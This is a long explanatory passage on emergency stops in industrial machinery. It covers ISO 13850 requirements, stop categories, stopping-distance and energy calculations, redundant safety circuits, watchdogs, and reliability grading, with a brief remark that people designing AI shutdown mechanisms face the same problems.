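# Emergency stops in machines, robots, vehicles and rockets, and what they teach about stopping AI systems

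## What does it mean for a machine to be stoppable?

An emergency stop lets one person halt a machine with a single action when it is about to do harm or has begun to. It is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. It has had an international standard since 1996, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Safety of machinery*, which developed from a 1992 European standard. The button is only the most visible part of stopping a machine safely. Many stops happen automatically, and a machine can still injure someone after it has stopped.

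### A robot behind a fence

Engineers call a robot and the equipment around it a robot cell. In one example, an arm with six joints welds metal parts inside a fence. Technicians enter through a door, and an operator loads parts through an opening on one side. A light curtain runs across the opening, with a row of infrared beams that detect anything passing through. One emergency stop button is beside the operator, and another is on the teach pendant, the hand-held unit technicians use to program the arm.

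Robots are a good example because their dangers are hard to see. *Industrial robots* (2015), from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), warns that nobody can judge these dangers by observation alone, because an arm may rest in a waiting position and then start again, or change speed and direction without notice. From 2005 to 2012, DGUV counted between 3 and 15 serious accidents a year on robots and similar handling systems in Germany, which had well over 100,000 robot systems installed.

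ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard on machine design known as ISO 12100, defines the basic terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means injury or damage to health. The swinging arm is a hazard, and so is the welding arc. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The arm is still the same hazard in an empty hall at night, but the risk is lower because nobody is there for it to hit. ISO assumes that a hazard will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures.

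A safe state is a condition that the machine can hold and in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small. For this cell it might be an arm at rest, with its motors unpowered, its brakes on and its gripper still closed, because dropping a heavy casting would create another hazard. A safe state need not be a standstill. In the 2010 edition, opening a guard door on a running machine produces a stop command. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the same standard, replaces this with a command to bring the machine to a safe state, which allows for machines that are unsafe when standing still.

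A safety function is one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. In a robot welding cell, the circuit that stops the arm when the door opens performs a safety function, because if it fails, a technician can walk up to a moving robot. The welding program does not, because its failure loses the factory a part. According to DGUV, the ordinary production program does not normally meet the requirements for safety functions, and the cell needs a separate protection system with duplicate channels.

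Safeguards keep people from the hazard. Some are guards, which are physical barriers such as the fence. The rest are protective devices, such as the light curtain and the interlock. The interlock is a switch on the door that prevents the arm from running while the door is open. Closing the door allows a restart but does not cause one.

### Three kinds of stop

ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses for the normal stop, the protective stop and the emergency stop.

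| | Trigger | What it protects | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | The operator or the program, in the course of work | The work and the equipment | By an ordinary start command |
| Protective stop | A safeguard or the control system, usually automatically | People near the hazard | In an orderly way, once someone has dealt with the cause |
| Emergency stop | A person, by a single action | People, the machine and the work in progress | By a manual reset, then a separate start command |

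ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* (2018), part of the robot maker's manual, describes a controller with separate inputs for protective stops and the emergency stop. The installer connects presence-sensing devices to the protective stop inputs. By default, the motors brake the arm in a protective stop and lose power after about a second, while an emergency stop cuts their power at once. Engineers call these stop categories 1 and 0, respectively.

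A protective stop can happen when no one is in danger. The arm may have struck an obstacle, or the program may be driving it too close to its limits. *Ignoring Robot Stops*, guidance from the manufacturer Universal Robots, tells users who find an obstacle to clear it and make sure people are out of the way. If the arm is too close to its limits, it tells them to reduce the load on the robot, for instance by lowering its accelerations. The company considers an application badly designed if it produces protective stops every day.

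The new clause on the normal stop is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, reports IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety software company. People who want to pause a robot will press whatever button is handy. That misuse matters because a stop that cuts the power and applies the brakes at speed wears the brakes, which may be needed in the next real emergency.

### Stopping distance and leftover energy

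No machine stops the instant it is told to. DGUV divides the stopping time into reaction time and braking time. During the reaction time, the signal travels, the controller processes it and relays switch, while the robot arm keeps moving at full speed. The reaction time is nearly constant. The braking time varies with the load, the speed and how far the arm is stretched out. When only the brakes stop the arm, it also varies with their temperature, wear and dirt.

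For steady braking, the distance travelled is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. Suppose an axis moves at 2 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 s and the brakes slow it at 4 m/s². It covers 0.2 m before braking starts and 0.5 m while braking, so it stops after 0.7 m and 0.6 s. Speed is expensive here, because braking distance grows with its square. At 4 m/s the same axis would need 2.4 m.

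These numbers determine where the safeguards go. Designers usually assume that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. In 0.6 s that person covers 0.96 m, so the light curtain has to stand about a metre from the nearest dangerous point, and further if its beams are widely spaced. If the door is closer than that, the designer adds a lock that holds it shut until the arm is still. Manufacturers publish stopping times and distances, but DGUV treats them only as standard values that need checking on the real installation. One measuring method it lists uses a light barrier and a tape measure.

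The cell still holds energy after it stops moving. A 100 kg load moving at 2 m/s carries 200 joules, which the brakes turn into heat. The same load hanging 1.5 m above the floor stores about 1,470 joules, which remain after the power is cut. Springs stay compressed, air stays under pressure in the gripper lines, and capacitors in the motor drives keep their charge for a while. Before anyone works on a machine, ISO's draft therefore calls for a means to disconnect every power supply, lock it off, drain or restrain the stored energy, and confirm that these steps have worked. Pressing the emergency stop does not replace them. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current emergency-stop standard, states that the function does not count as prevention of an unexpected start-up.

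Keeping the arm still can also be wrong if it has pinned someone against the fence. The draft's suggestions for rescue include providing a way to move parts of the machine by hand, or reverse them, after an emergency stop.

### Where the button ranks

ISO 12100 puts risk reduction in a fixed order, which the draft revision keeps. Designers first try to remove the hazard, for example by making an arm lighter or slower, reducing its force, or making a gap wide enough for a hand to fit safely or too narrow for one to enter. Where that isn't feasible, they add safeguards such as fences, interlocked doors and light curtains. They then tell users about the remaining risks through manuals, warning signs and training requirements. The order is based on experience. ISO observes that a measure built into the machine is likely to keep working, whereas good safeguards can fail or people can defeat them,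 and users may not follow instructions.

The emergency stop belongs to the middle step, where it ranks below safeguards. ISO classes it as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it in place of safeguards. The 1996 edition of the standard called it a "backup measure". The operator's reaction time supports this ranking. If the operator takes one second to notice a problem and hit the button, an arm moving at 2 m/s travels two metres before the 0.7 m of stopping distance begins. The light curtain avoids that one-second delay. ISO exempts machines from the standard if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

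The button is still useful in cases that the designers of the safeguards did not foresee, where a late stop is usually better than none.

### Standards and the law

Machine-safety standards come in three tiers. Type A covers principles for all machinery, and ISO 12100 is the only one. Type B covers one aspect of safety or one kind of device across many machines, as the emergency-stop standard does. Type C covers a particular kind of machine, such as industrial robots, and takes precedence where it differs from the other two. None of them is law. European Union legislation sets out essential requirements in general terms, and the European Commission lists approved "harmonised" standards in the EU's Official Journal. As DGUV explains, a manufacturer who follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. One who does not may still sell the machine, but has to document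 the risk assessment and the measures chosen instead. An annex to the European edition of the robot standard, ISO (2025), matches its stop clauses one by one to the legal requirements for normal, operational and emergency stops. A new Machinery Regulation will replace the present directive on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*. It also reports that two drafts of the new ISO 12100 failed their votes and that a third went out for comment in August 2026, while the 2010 edition remains current. Outside Europe, countries adopt the standards nationally. The United States and Canada have both issued the robot standard under their own numbers, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*.

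### The five parts of a stop

Whatever triggers it, a stop has five parts, and it fails if any one of them fails.

1. Detecting the need. The light curtain registers a hand, or the operator sees the arm swing towards a colleague.
2. Deciding. For the light curtain this is a fixed rule that an engineer chose long before: if something breaks a beam, stop. The operator has to decide on the spot. ISO tries to make that easy by requiring a design in which nobody needs to weigh the consequences before pressing.
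3. Transmitting the command. The signal passes from the button or sensor, through the safety part of the control system, to the devices that control power.
4. Removing the energy or motion. Heavy-duty switches cut the supply to the motors, valves shut off fluid power, clutches disconnect moving parts and brakes slow them.
5. Holding the safe state. The button latches, and no start command has any effect on the stopped machinery until someone releases it by hand. Releasing it does not restart the arm.

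ISO's term "emergency stop equipment" covers only the hardware for input, processing and output. It excludes the person who has to notice and decide, although the timeline in the 1996 edition begins when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary.

People who design ways to shut down AI systems, popularly called AI kill switches, have to solve the same five problems as machine builders, who have spent decades writing down what goes wrong with each. The two fields are also starting to deal with the same machines. ISO's draft lists unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of AI among the reasons a machine may malfunction.

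## What must an emergency stop do?

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, is only 11 pages long. The current edition is the third, ISO (2015). ISO opened a review of it in October 2025, but the British standards catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026. Most of its requirements make sense when one considers the person at the button, who has very little time and may never have worked on the machine before.

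### Pressing and resetting

A single human action must trigger the stop. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve catch in a roller should not have to unlock a screen or confirm a choice. According to Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?*, touchscreens are unsuitable for other reasons too. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes electrical standards, requires the button to force an electrical contact open directly, and a touchscreen cannot do that. An on-screen button also disappears if the screen loses power or someone reprograms it.

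The stop must be available at all times, in every operating mode. A machine tool might have an automatic mode with the guards closed and a setting mode in which a technician works slowly with a guard open. Selecting one mode disables the controls of the other, except for the emergency stop. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2014) rejects the "flap stop", a popular design found on some small bench drills, on these grounds. It is a hinged yellow flap that covers the ordinary start and stop switches and has a red mushroom button on it. Hitting the closed flap presses the stop switch underneath, but if a user has left the flap open, hitting the red button does nothing.

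An emergency stop also overrides every other function. In its guide to the EU's machinery directive, the European Commission gives two reasons why even an ordinary stop should take priority over a start command. On a machine with several workstations, one operator might press start just after another has pressed stop. A start button might also jam and keep sending the start command.

The button latches, so the worker can let go and run to help without cancelling the stop command. A power cut must not cancel it either. EU law also requires that the button never latch without sending a stop command. Otherwise a worker could see the button pressed in and think a live machine is safe.

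ISO wants people to inspect the machine and find out why someone pressed the button before they release it, and the manual must include this instruction. Restarting still takes a separate command, because the person at the button may not be able to see everyone near the machine. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide, notes that the standard requires a deliberate reset but has no rule to prevent an unintended one, which is especially dangerous when several people are inside the machine. Factories used to rely on buttons that only a key could release. ISO now discourages these, because a key left in the button can injure the hand that strikes it. IDEC recommends buttons that take padlocks, which it sells, so that each worker can add a lock and keep the key.

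### Stopping without causing new harm

ISO requires an emergency stop to end dangerous movement without creating additional hazards or needing further human action. The designer may need to choose a particular rate of deceleration or have parts shut down in a set order.

Some equipment has to keep running during an emergency stop. A magnetic chuck, for example, holds a workpiece with an electromagnet, and cutting its power while the workpiece is spinning would throw the piece off. Brakes may also need power. The European Commission adds cooling systems and dust extractors as examples. ISO also forbids an emergency stop from interfering with other protective functions, such as fire suppression and the release of trapped people.

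If a pair of rollers has drawn in someone's hand, stopping the rollers prevents further injury but leaves the hand trapped. The Commission says the emergency stop must then either open the gap automatically or let someone open it. ISO allows an emergency stop to reverse a movement, but its standard does not cover how to design the reversal.

### Who weighs the consequences?

Under clause 4.1.1.6, an emergency stop must be designed so that deciding to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects".

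Without this rule, the operator at the rollers would have perhaps a second to work out whether the upper roller will drop, whether material from the next machine will pile up against the victim, and whether it would be better to wait until the current sheet has passed through. Clause 4.1.1.6 requires the designer, who has months and can consult drawings, test results and colleagues, to answer these questions in advance. The designer does this by adding a brake to the upper roller, making the button stop the neighbouring machine too, and providing a way to open the gap, so that the operator only has to judge whether something looks wrong.

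This requirement depends on many of the others. If pressing the button sometimes drops a load, experienced operators will learn to think before they press it, regardless of the manual's instructions.

Even with this clause, stopping a press may scrap an expensive part or lose an hour's production, and an operator may worry about that. The clause assumes that the designer can find a response that will be acceptable whenever someone presses the button. That is realistic for most factory machines, which have a limited set of movements and stay in one place. It is harder when the right response depends on circumstances, as with machines that are dangerous to stop.

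### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the control system removes power from the motors immediately. In category 1, it uses that power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes the power. In category 2, it makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on. *E-Stop*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer Leuze, explains that only categories 0 and 1 can serve as emergency stops.

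Take a large lathe whose spindle and workpiece turn at 3,000 revolutions per minute, or 314 radians per second. Suppose their moment of inertia J, which measures how hard it is to change their rotation, is 2 kg·m². Their kinetic energy is

E = ½Jω² = ½ × 2 × 314² ≈ 99,000 joules

where ω is the speed of rotation. That is nearly 500 times the energy of the moving 100 kg load in the earlier robot example. Bearing friction and air resistance exert a braking torque of about 10.5 N·m. If nothing else slows the spindle, and this torque stays constant, it stops after

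t = Jω/T = (2 × 314)/10.5 ≈ 60 seconds

where T is the torque. If the motor helps to brake it, bringing the total torque to 157 N·m, it stops in 4 seconds.

| | Power to the motor | Time to stop | Turns before stopping | Suitable as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Removed at once | 60 s | 1,500 | Yes |
| Category 1 | Kept on for braking, then removed | 4 s | 100 | Yes |
| Category 2 | Kept on throughout | 4 s | 100 | No |

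Category 0 is the simplest choice, because it works even if the motor's controller has failed. It suits a slow conveyor, which friction stops almost immediately. But with category 0, this lathe would turn another 1,500 times while someone's sleeve was caught in it, so the designer chooses category 1.

The designer still has to decide how hard to brake. Stopping in half a second would take about 1,260 N·m of torque, which might tear the workpiece out of its chuck. Category 1 also depends on the controller working for those four seconds. A timer can cut the power after, say, five seconds, whether or not the spindle has stopped. If the braking has failed, the spindle will then coast for about a minute, so the guard door should stay locked until the spindle is still, not just until the timer runs out. A mechanical brake that springs on when the power goes off would make category 0 fast enough,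 but it would have to absorb almost all of the 99,000 joules as heat.

Category 2 stops the lathe just as quickly and is useful when the operator pauses to measure a part and then carries on. But the motor still has power, so a fault in the control system can start it again. The European Commission therefore requires such systems to monitor the standstill continuously. In an emergency, the control system itself may be faulty, but a faulty start command cannot turn a motor that has no power. The Commission accepts that some components may need power even after an emergency stop, for example to keep a part from falling.

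### Emergency switching off

An emergency stop ends a dangerous movement, while emergency switching off cuts the energy supply, for instance when someone is touching a live conductor. People often confuse the two, but Leuze explains that a machine can still be live after it stops moving, or keep moving after it is disconnected. After an emergency stop, the mains may still supply the motor's drive electronics, even though they no longer power the motor. After emergency switching off, a heavy spindle keeps turning, and a vertical axis without a brake may drop.

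Some machines use their main power switch for both purposes. The Commission's 2014 paper treats this as an exception. The switch must be within easy reach, able to interrupt the current of a running motor, and red, and any background must be yellow. It would be a poor choice for the lathe above because it could only provide a category 0 stop.

### How much should one button stop?

The span of control is the section of machinery that an emergency stop button stops. By default it is the whole machine, so that anyone can press the nearest button without first working out what it stops. ISO allows smaller spans where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily.

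A packing line might have a filling machine, a conveyor, a heated tunnel that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles, and a robot that stacks the packs. If every emergency stop button stopped the whole line, pressing the robot's would leave packs in the hot tunnel, where the film might catch fire. The designer therefore keeps the tunnel's belt running when someone presses the filler's button or the robot's. The tunnel has its own button, which stops the belt, turns off the heaters and lifts the hood to let the heat out. ISO allows two buttons to stop some of the same equipment, so the filler's button and the tunnel's both stop the conveyor between the two machines.

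But packs still leaving the tunnel could push into the robot's area, where a technician may be freeing a jam. The Commission requires designers to arrange the boundaries between zones so that a running zone cannot endanger people in a stopped one. Here, a table between the tunnel and the robot could collect the packs.

ISO sets further conditions for dividing a line. Workers must be able to tell at each button what it stops and which hazard it is for. Using one button must not increase the danger anywhere on the line or prevent another button from working. Designers must also consider what a person at each button can see, hear and smell when they draw the boundaries. Leuze suggests that a span might cover everything visible from the button, and complains that ISO does not clearly define how to mark a smaller one. This is a real weakness, because every division brings back some of the thinking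 that clause 4.1.1.6 is supposed to remove, since a person who has to study a diagram to find the right button is already considering the effects.

When several machines share a span of control, a central controller can receive the stop signal from one machine and pass it to the others. No machine may start until someone has released every emergency stop button that applies to it.

### Colour and position

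ISO requires the button to be red and, where practicable, the background to be yellow, and it advises against text or symbols on either. IDEC explains that a worker who cannot read a label may hesitate, and that even one who can will probably recognise the colours faster. An arrow showing which way to twist the button to release it should be nearly the same red as the button, because someone in a hurry might think they have to twist the button to stop the machine.

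Every operator station needs an emergency stop button unless the risk assessment shows otherwise. Entrances, exits and loading points may need one too. ISO recommends mounting hand-operated buttons between 0.6 and 1.7 m above the floor. It sets no maximum distance between them, but some standards for particular machines do. On packaging machines, nobody should have to walk more than 5 m to reach one. This takes about three seconds at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed designers usually assume. A draft conveyor standard would allow 20 m on long straight lines, which takes more than 12 seconds to walk. A rope along the conveyor avoids the walk, since pulling it anywhere triggers the stop.

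The Commission suggests foot pedals, or bars that other parts of the body can push, where a machine might catch both of the operator's hands. It also recommends extra buttons inside danger zones that the operator can't see from the controls, so that someone inside who can't get out in time can keep the machine from starting.

Making a stop button easy to hit also makes it easier to hit by accident. ISO tells designers to prevent accidental presses mainly through placement, for example by keeping the button away from busy walkways. They may put a protective collar around the button only when it is necessary and nothing else is practicable. IDEC reports that before the 2015 edition of the standard, machine tools and food machinery could not have collars at all. On construction machines, a collar also keeps debris from jamming the button, but the Commission's 2014 paper called full collars unacceptable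 in principle unless tests showed that a particular design was suitable.

### Buttons that may be dead

Factories increasingly want teach pendants that they can unplug from one robot and connect to another, or use without a cable. The red stop button on a disconnected pendant does nothing. The operator may know this, but Hoist Magazine points out that an untrained bystander cannot tell whether a wireless controller is active or which machine it belongs to, and might waste time pressing its stop button.

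ISO therefore requires at least one permanently available button on the machine itself. The manufacturer must also prevent confusion about whether the pendant's button is active, in at least one of three ways: the button lights up in a different colour when active, a cover hides it when inactive, or the pendant has a proper storage place.

Some emergency stop buttons light up to show that they are active, but the light can be wrong. *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), from DGUV's research institute IFA, warns that someone may rely on a dead button if it is lit, and that an operator may not use a working button if it is dark. On a hand-held pendant, IFA considers the lit but dead button worse, and wants the machine to check for that fault as reliably as it performs the emergency stop itself. It accepts a slightly lower standard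 for detecting a dark but working button on a pendant, because the machine has other buttons nearby. It does not accept that lower standard for a fixed button. In every case, the machine should stop if it detects a fault in the light. The light must also be visible in direct sunlight and last 20 years.

Wireless links can drop out. FME (2024), a Dutch industry association, advises that restoring a lost connection must not start the machine or reset an emergency stop. Under EU law, remote-controlled mobile machines must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

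### Why the button is only a backup

The emergency stop cannot replace safeguards because, according to the European Commission's guide, the button does not itself protect anyone. It lets people prevent an accident, or make one less severe, when a hazard has arisen despite the guards. A machine with a light curtain or a pressure-sensitive mat still needs a button, because the Commission's 2014 paper does not accept either as an emergency stop device.

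Two groups of machines are exempt from the emergency stop requirement. The first is hand-held and hand-operated machines, such as portable drills, where the operator's hand is already on the controls. The second is machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. For example, if a large rotor would break apart under harder braking, an emergency stop could be no faster than the normal one. In that case, the Commission requires the normal stop control to be easy to see, recognise and reach, even for people who do not know the machine.

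### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, turns most of these principles into legal duties for manufacturers. Machinery must have one or more emergency stop devices that are clearly visible and quick to reach, and that stop the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The regulation keeps the directive's rules on latching, resetting and exemptions almost word for word. On linked machines, the button must also stop any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The regulation adds that losing a network connection, like losing power, must not create a hazard or prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. The emergency-stop rules do not apply to the driving function of mobile machines, which has its own braking requirements.

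American law is more fragmented. According to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, has no comprehensive rule on emergency stops. It has rules for particular machines and a general requirement to protect workers from moving machinery. One of its rules requires emergency stop buttons to be red, but none covers the background colour. The yellow background comes from NFPA 79, the National Fire Protection Association's electrical standard for industrial machinery, which largely matches ISO on emergency stops. OSHA also requires the word "STOP" on the button for powered platforms used on the outside of buildings, whereas ISO advises against any text.

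OSHA can still act where it has no specific rule, because the General Duty Clause requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. It has referred to NFPA 79 in such cases, according to J. J. Keller (2024). In 2007 it cited an employer whose operator station had no emergency stop that could halt all the dangerous moving parts, including belts, gears and cutting heads. OSHA holds the employer responsible for a missing emergency stop, whereas in the EU the manufacturer has to provide one before selling the machine.

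## How does a stop circuit keep working when its parts fail?

An emergency stop button may go unused for years and then has to work the first time someone presses it. Meanwhile, a contact can weld, a cable can fray or a valve can stick, and the machine will still run as normal. Designers therefore assume that parts will fail, and arrange the circuit so that a fault either stops the machine at once or leaves a second way to stop it. They also try to make sure the fault is found before the second way fails too.

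### From the button to the motor

On the large lathe described earlier, pressing the button opens two electrical contacts, each wired separately to a safety relay, a unit that monitors the circuit. The relay signals the drive, the electronics that regulate the motor, to brake the spindle. A few seconds later it opens two contactors, heavy-duty switches placed one after the other in the motor's supply. The circuit therefore has two channels, each with its own contact, wiring and contactor, and either one can cut the power.

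The button's contacts are normally closed, meaning current flows through them while the machine runs and pressing the button interrupts it. If a forklift cuts the wire, the current stops and so does the machine. With normally open contacts, the same cut would disable the button without any warning.

A surge of current can weld a closed contact, and the spring that separates the contacts in an ordinary switch may be too weak to break the weld. An emergency stop button therefore needs direct opening action, in which rigid parts carry the force of the hand to the contact and break the weld. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), IFA's handbook on the standard ISO 13849-1, explains that this is dependable enough for designers, under certain conditions, to leave the failure out of their calculations, which engineers call a fault exclusion. The exclusion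 does not cover a contact block that comes loose from the back of the button. The contact then stays closed however hard someone presses, so some manufacturers add a contact that opens when the block falls off.

A crushed cable can short the two channels together, which has no effect at first. But if one of the button's contacts later fails to open, current flows through it and the short to both of the relay's inputs, and the relay cannot detect that anyone has pressed the button. To find such shorts early, many relays interrupt the signal in each channel for about a millisecond, at different times. If the wires are touching, current from the other channel keeps the signal on during the interruption, and the relay stops the machine.

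The relay also compares the channels. If only one opens, it stops the lathe and blocks a restart until both have opened and closed again. This block can be cleared without a repair when several buttons share the same pair of wires, which Leuze notes is allowed. Suppose one contact in button A has stuck closed. Someone presses A, the lathe stops and the relay blocks the restart. Someone else then presses and releases button B, which opens and closes both channels correctly, so the relay accepts the reset. Button A is still faulty, and a second fault will disable it. Hauke and colleagues warn that position switches wired in series can mask faults in this way, and give such circuits a lower rating.

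Contactors can weld too, because they switch large currents. If one welds shut, the other still cuts the power. Each contactor also has a small extra contact, linked mechanically to the main ones so that it cannot close while a main contact is welded. The relay allows a start only if both extra contacts are closed. This check catches the weld at the next start, but a machine that runs for months without stopping could have a welded contactor all that time.

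Many newer drives can do the contactors' job with a function called safe torque off. The motor turns because transistors in the drive keep switching the current between its windings. Safe torque off blocks the signals to those transistors, usually through two separate circuits, so the motor produces no torque. One short-circuited transistor cannot keep the motor turning. In a permanent-magnet motor, two such failures at once can make the shaft jerk by up to 180° divided by the number of pole pairs, or 45° with four pairs. The designer has to check that a jerk of that size is harmless.

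Safe torque off gives a category 0 stop. Safe stop 1 brakes the motor and then applies safe torque off, which gives a category 1 stop. If the braking fails, the timer described earlier can trigger safe torque off. Neither function will hold up a hanging load, which needs a mechanical brake.

### De-energise to trip

Normally closed contacts follow a wider principle called de-energise to trip, in which the machine needs power or a signal to keep running and stops if it loses it. Mechanical parts can use springs to do the same. A robot's brake, for example, has an electromagnet that holds it open and a spring that clamps it shut when the power fails.

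This protects against cut wires, loose terminals, blown fuses and dead power supplies, but not against faults that let current flow where it should not, such as welded contacts and short circuits. The circuit above needs its extra checks because of those faults.

A spring may fail to move a valve that is rarely switched. Hauke and colleagues describe how the seals of pneumatic valves swell when they stay in one position, and how fine dirt settles in the gaps of hydraulic valves until the valves stick. They recommend using much stronger springs than the valve normally needs and switching the valve regularly, for example at least every eight hours.

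A de-energise-to-trip circuit can cause spurious trips, in which a fault such as a loose terminal halts production even though nobody is in danger. Designers of some systems accept the opposite risk, that a fault will prevent a trip when one is needed. A gas fire extinguisher that went off whenever a wire broke could suffocate people in the room, so it needs a signal to trigger it, and a small monitoring current runs through the wire to reveal a break. Other systems use three channels and stop only when at least two signal a stop, a method that matters most where stopping is itself dangerous.

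### Watchdogs and heartbeats

If a computer's program freezes while an output is on, the output stays on, much like a welded contact. A watchdog guards against this with a timer that the program must restart at regular intervals. If it doesn't, the timer runs out and resets the computer or cuts the power. A heartbeat does the same job between two devices. Each sends the other a regular signal, and the receiver triggers a stop when the signal is missing. The EU rule that remote-controlled machines must stop when they lose their validation signal relies on such a signal.

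A signal can arrive and still be useless, for instance if a faulty transmitter keeps repeating its last message. *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology carried out with Volvo Group, describes one solution. Two processors send each other a 32-bit message every 5 milliseconds. Each message contains the sender's status, a counter that goes up with each message, a pattern that changes with the counter, and a check value calculated from the rest. The receiver rejects a frozen message because its counter does not advance, and a corrupted one because its check value is wrong. If no valid message arrives for 30 milliseconds, the receiver goes into a fault state.

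A short time limit causes spurious trips whenever a message is slightly late, but a long one adds to the reaction time. At 2 m/s, a limit of 50 milliseconds lets an arm travel another 10 cm before it starts to brake.

A watchdog is also less useful the more it has in common with the computer it monitors. Hauke and colleagues reject a watchdog that exists only as software, and they accept one on the same chip as the program it checks only if the chip meets special rules for separation. Even a separate watchdog shows only that the part of the program that restarts it is still running, so it can miss a crash in the part that reads the stop button.

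### Grading the circuit

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a, the least reliable, to PL e. The required level depends on whether an injury would be serious, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long periods, and whether they could get out of the way. Hauke and colleagues apply these criteria to a paper-cutting guillotine. Its safety functions need PL e because the knife can amputate a hand, the operator reaches under it in every cycle, and it falls too fast to avoid.

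IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses a second scale, with safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. IEC 62061 adapts that standard to machinery. Manufacturers may use either IEC 62061 or ISO 13849-1, and *Machine safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, shows how the scales correspond. The third column of the table below converts the failure rates into years of continuous operation.

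| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one dangerous failure | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | None |
| b | 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

A dangerous failure is one that would keep the stop from working. A broken wire that stops the machine unnecessarily is a safe failure.

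Leuze's guide to ISO 13850 gives PL c as the minimum for an emergency stop and adds that a single channel may be enough. Emergency stops often exceed this minimum because they share circuits with the safeguards. On the guillotine, connecting a two-channel button to the existing safety circuits brings the emergency stop up to PL e.

The grade applies to the whole path from button to motor, and the failure rates of its parts add up. Suppose one button stops three drives through one safety controller. If each of these five parts has 5×10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, each reaches PL e by itself, but the complete stop has a rate of 2.5×10⁻⁷ and reaches only PL d.

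### What determines the performance level

The circuit's structure limits the grade it can reach. ISO 13849-1 describes five structures, which it calls categories. These are unrelated to stop categories 0, 1 and 2.

| Category | Structure | Effect of a single fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Can disable the stop | b |
| 1 | One channel with well-tried parts | Can disable the stop, but is less likely | c |
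| 2 | One channel with regular automatic tests | Can disable the stop until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels, with some faults detected | Stop still works, but undetected faults can add up | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels, with nearly all faults detected | Stop still works, even if undetected faults add up | e |

A well-tried part has a long record in similar uses, or its maker has shown that it suits safety work. Microprocessors and other complex electronics generally do not qualify.

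Within a category, the grade depends on how long the parts last and how well the circuit tests itself. The standard measures how long parts last by their mean time to dangerous failure, and rates 3 to 10 years as low, 10 to 30 as medium and 30 to 100 as high. A channel can fail well before its mean time. If channels have a mean of 100 years and a constant failure rate, about 18% will fail dangerously within 20 years, the working life the standard assumes. Except in category 4, a designer may count a mean of at most 100 years, so that excellent parts cannot make up for a poor structure.

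Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit's own tests detect. The standard counts 60% as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high. If a channel has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and 90% coverage, 10⁻⁷ per hour go undetected. Detecting a failure helps only if the circuit can then stop the machine in time. If a test finds that the only contactor has welded shut, the circuit needs another way to cut the power.

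Tests also have to be frequent enough. In category 2, a test must find the fault before anyone needs the stop, so the standard requires at least 100 tests for every expected use. Hauke and colleagues calculate that the probability of failure rises by about 10% at 25 tests per use. With two channels, a test only has to find the first fault before the second channel fails, so tests can be much less frequent. For contactors that show a fault only when they switch, European test bodies recommend at least one test a month for PL e and one a year for PL d in category 3. Hauke and colleagues want these tests automated wherever possible. In their experience, people often skip manual tests because of idleness, time pressure or poor organisation.

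### Failures per hour and failures on demand

An operator may reach through a light curtain hundreds of times a day. If the curtain fails, the machine will still be moving the next time someone reaches in, and a yearly inspection would come far too late. Engineers therefore rate such functions by how often they fail, measured in dangerous failures per hour.

An emergency stop may be needed only once in several years. It can fail and be repaired in between without hurting anyone, so the more useful figure is the probability that it will not work when needed, called the probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508 uses this figure for functions needed no more than once a year. Lundteigen notes that designers often treat emergency stops as high-demand functions, even though some are needed rarely enough to count as low-demand.

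Take a single channel with λ = 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 114 years on average. It has no automatic tests, but a technician tests it once a year and repairs any fault. This is a proof test. The probability that the channel has failed grows steadily from zero just after the test to about λT just before the next one, where T is the 8,760 hours between tests. The average is half of that:

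λT/2 = (10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 ≈ 4.4×10⁻³

In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret this number as the fraction of time the function is out of order. Here that is about 38 hours a year. If someone needs the button once every five years, it will fail when needed about once in 1,100 years. A company with a thousand such machines should expect nearly one such failure a year.

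Now add a second, identical channel that can stop the machine by itself. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time t after the test is (λt)², and its average over the year is

(λT)²/3 ≈ 2.6×10⁻⁵

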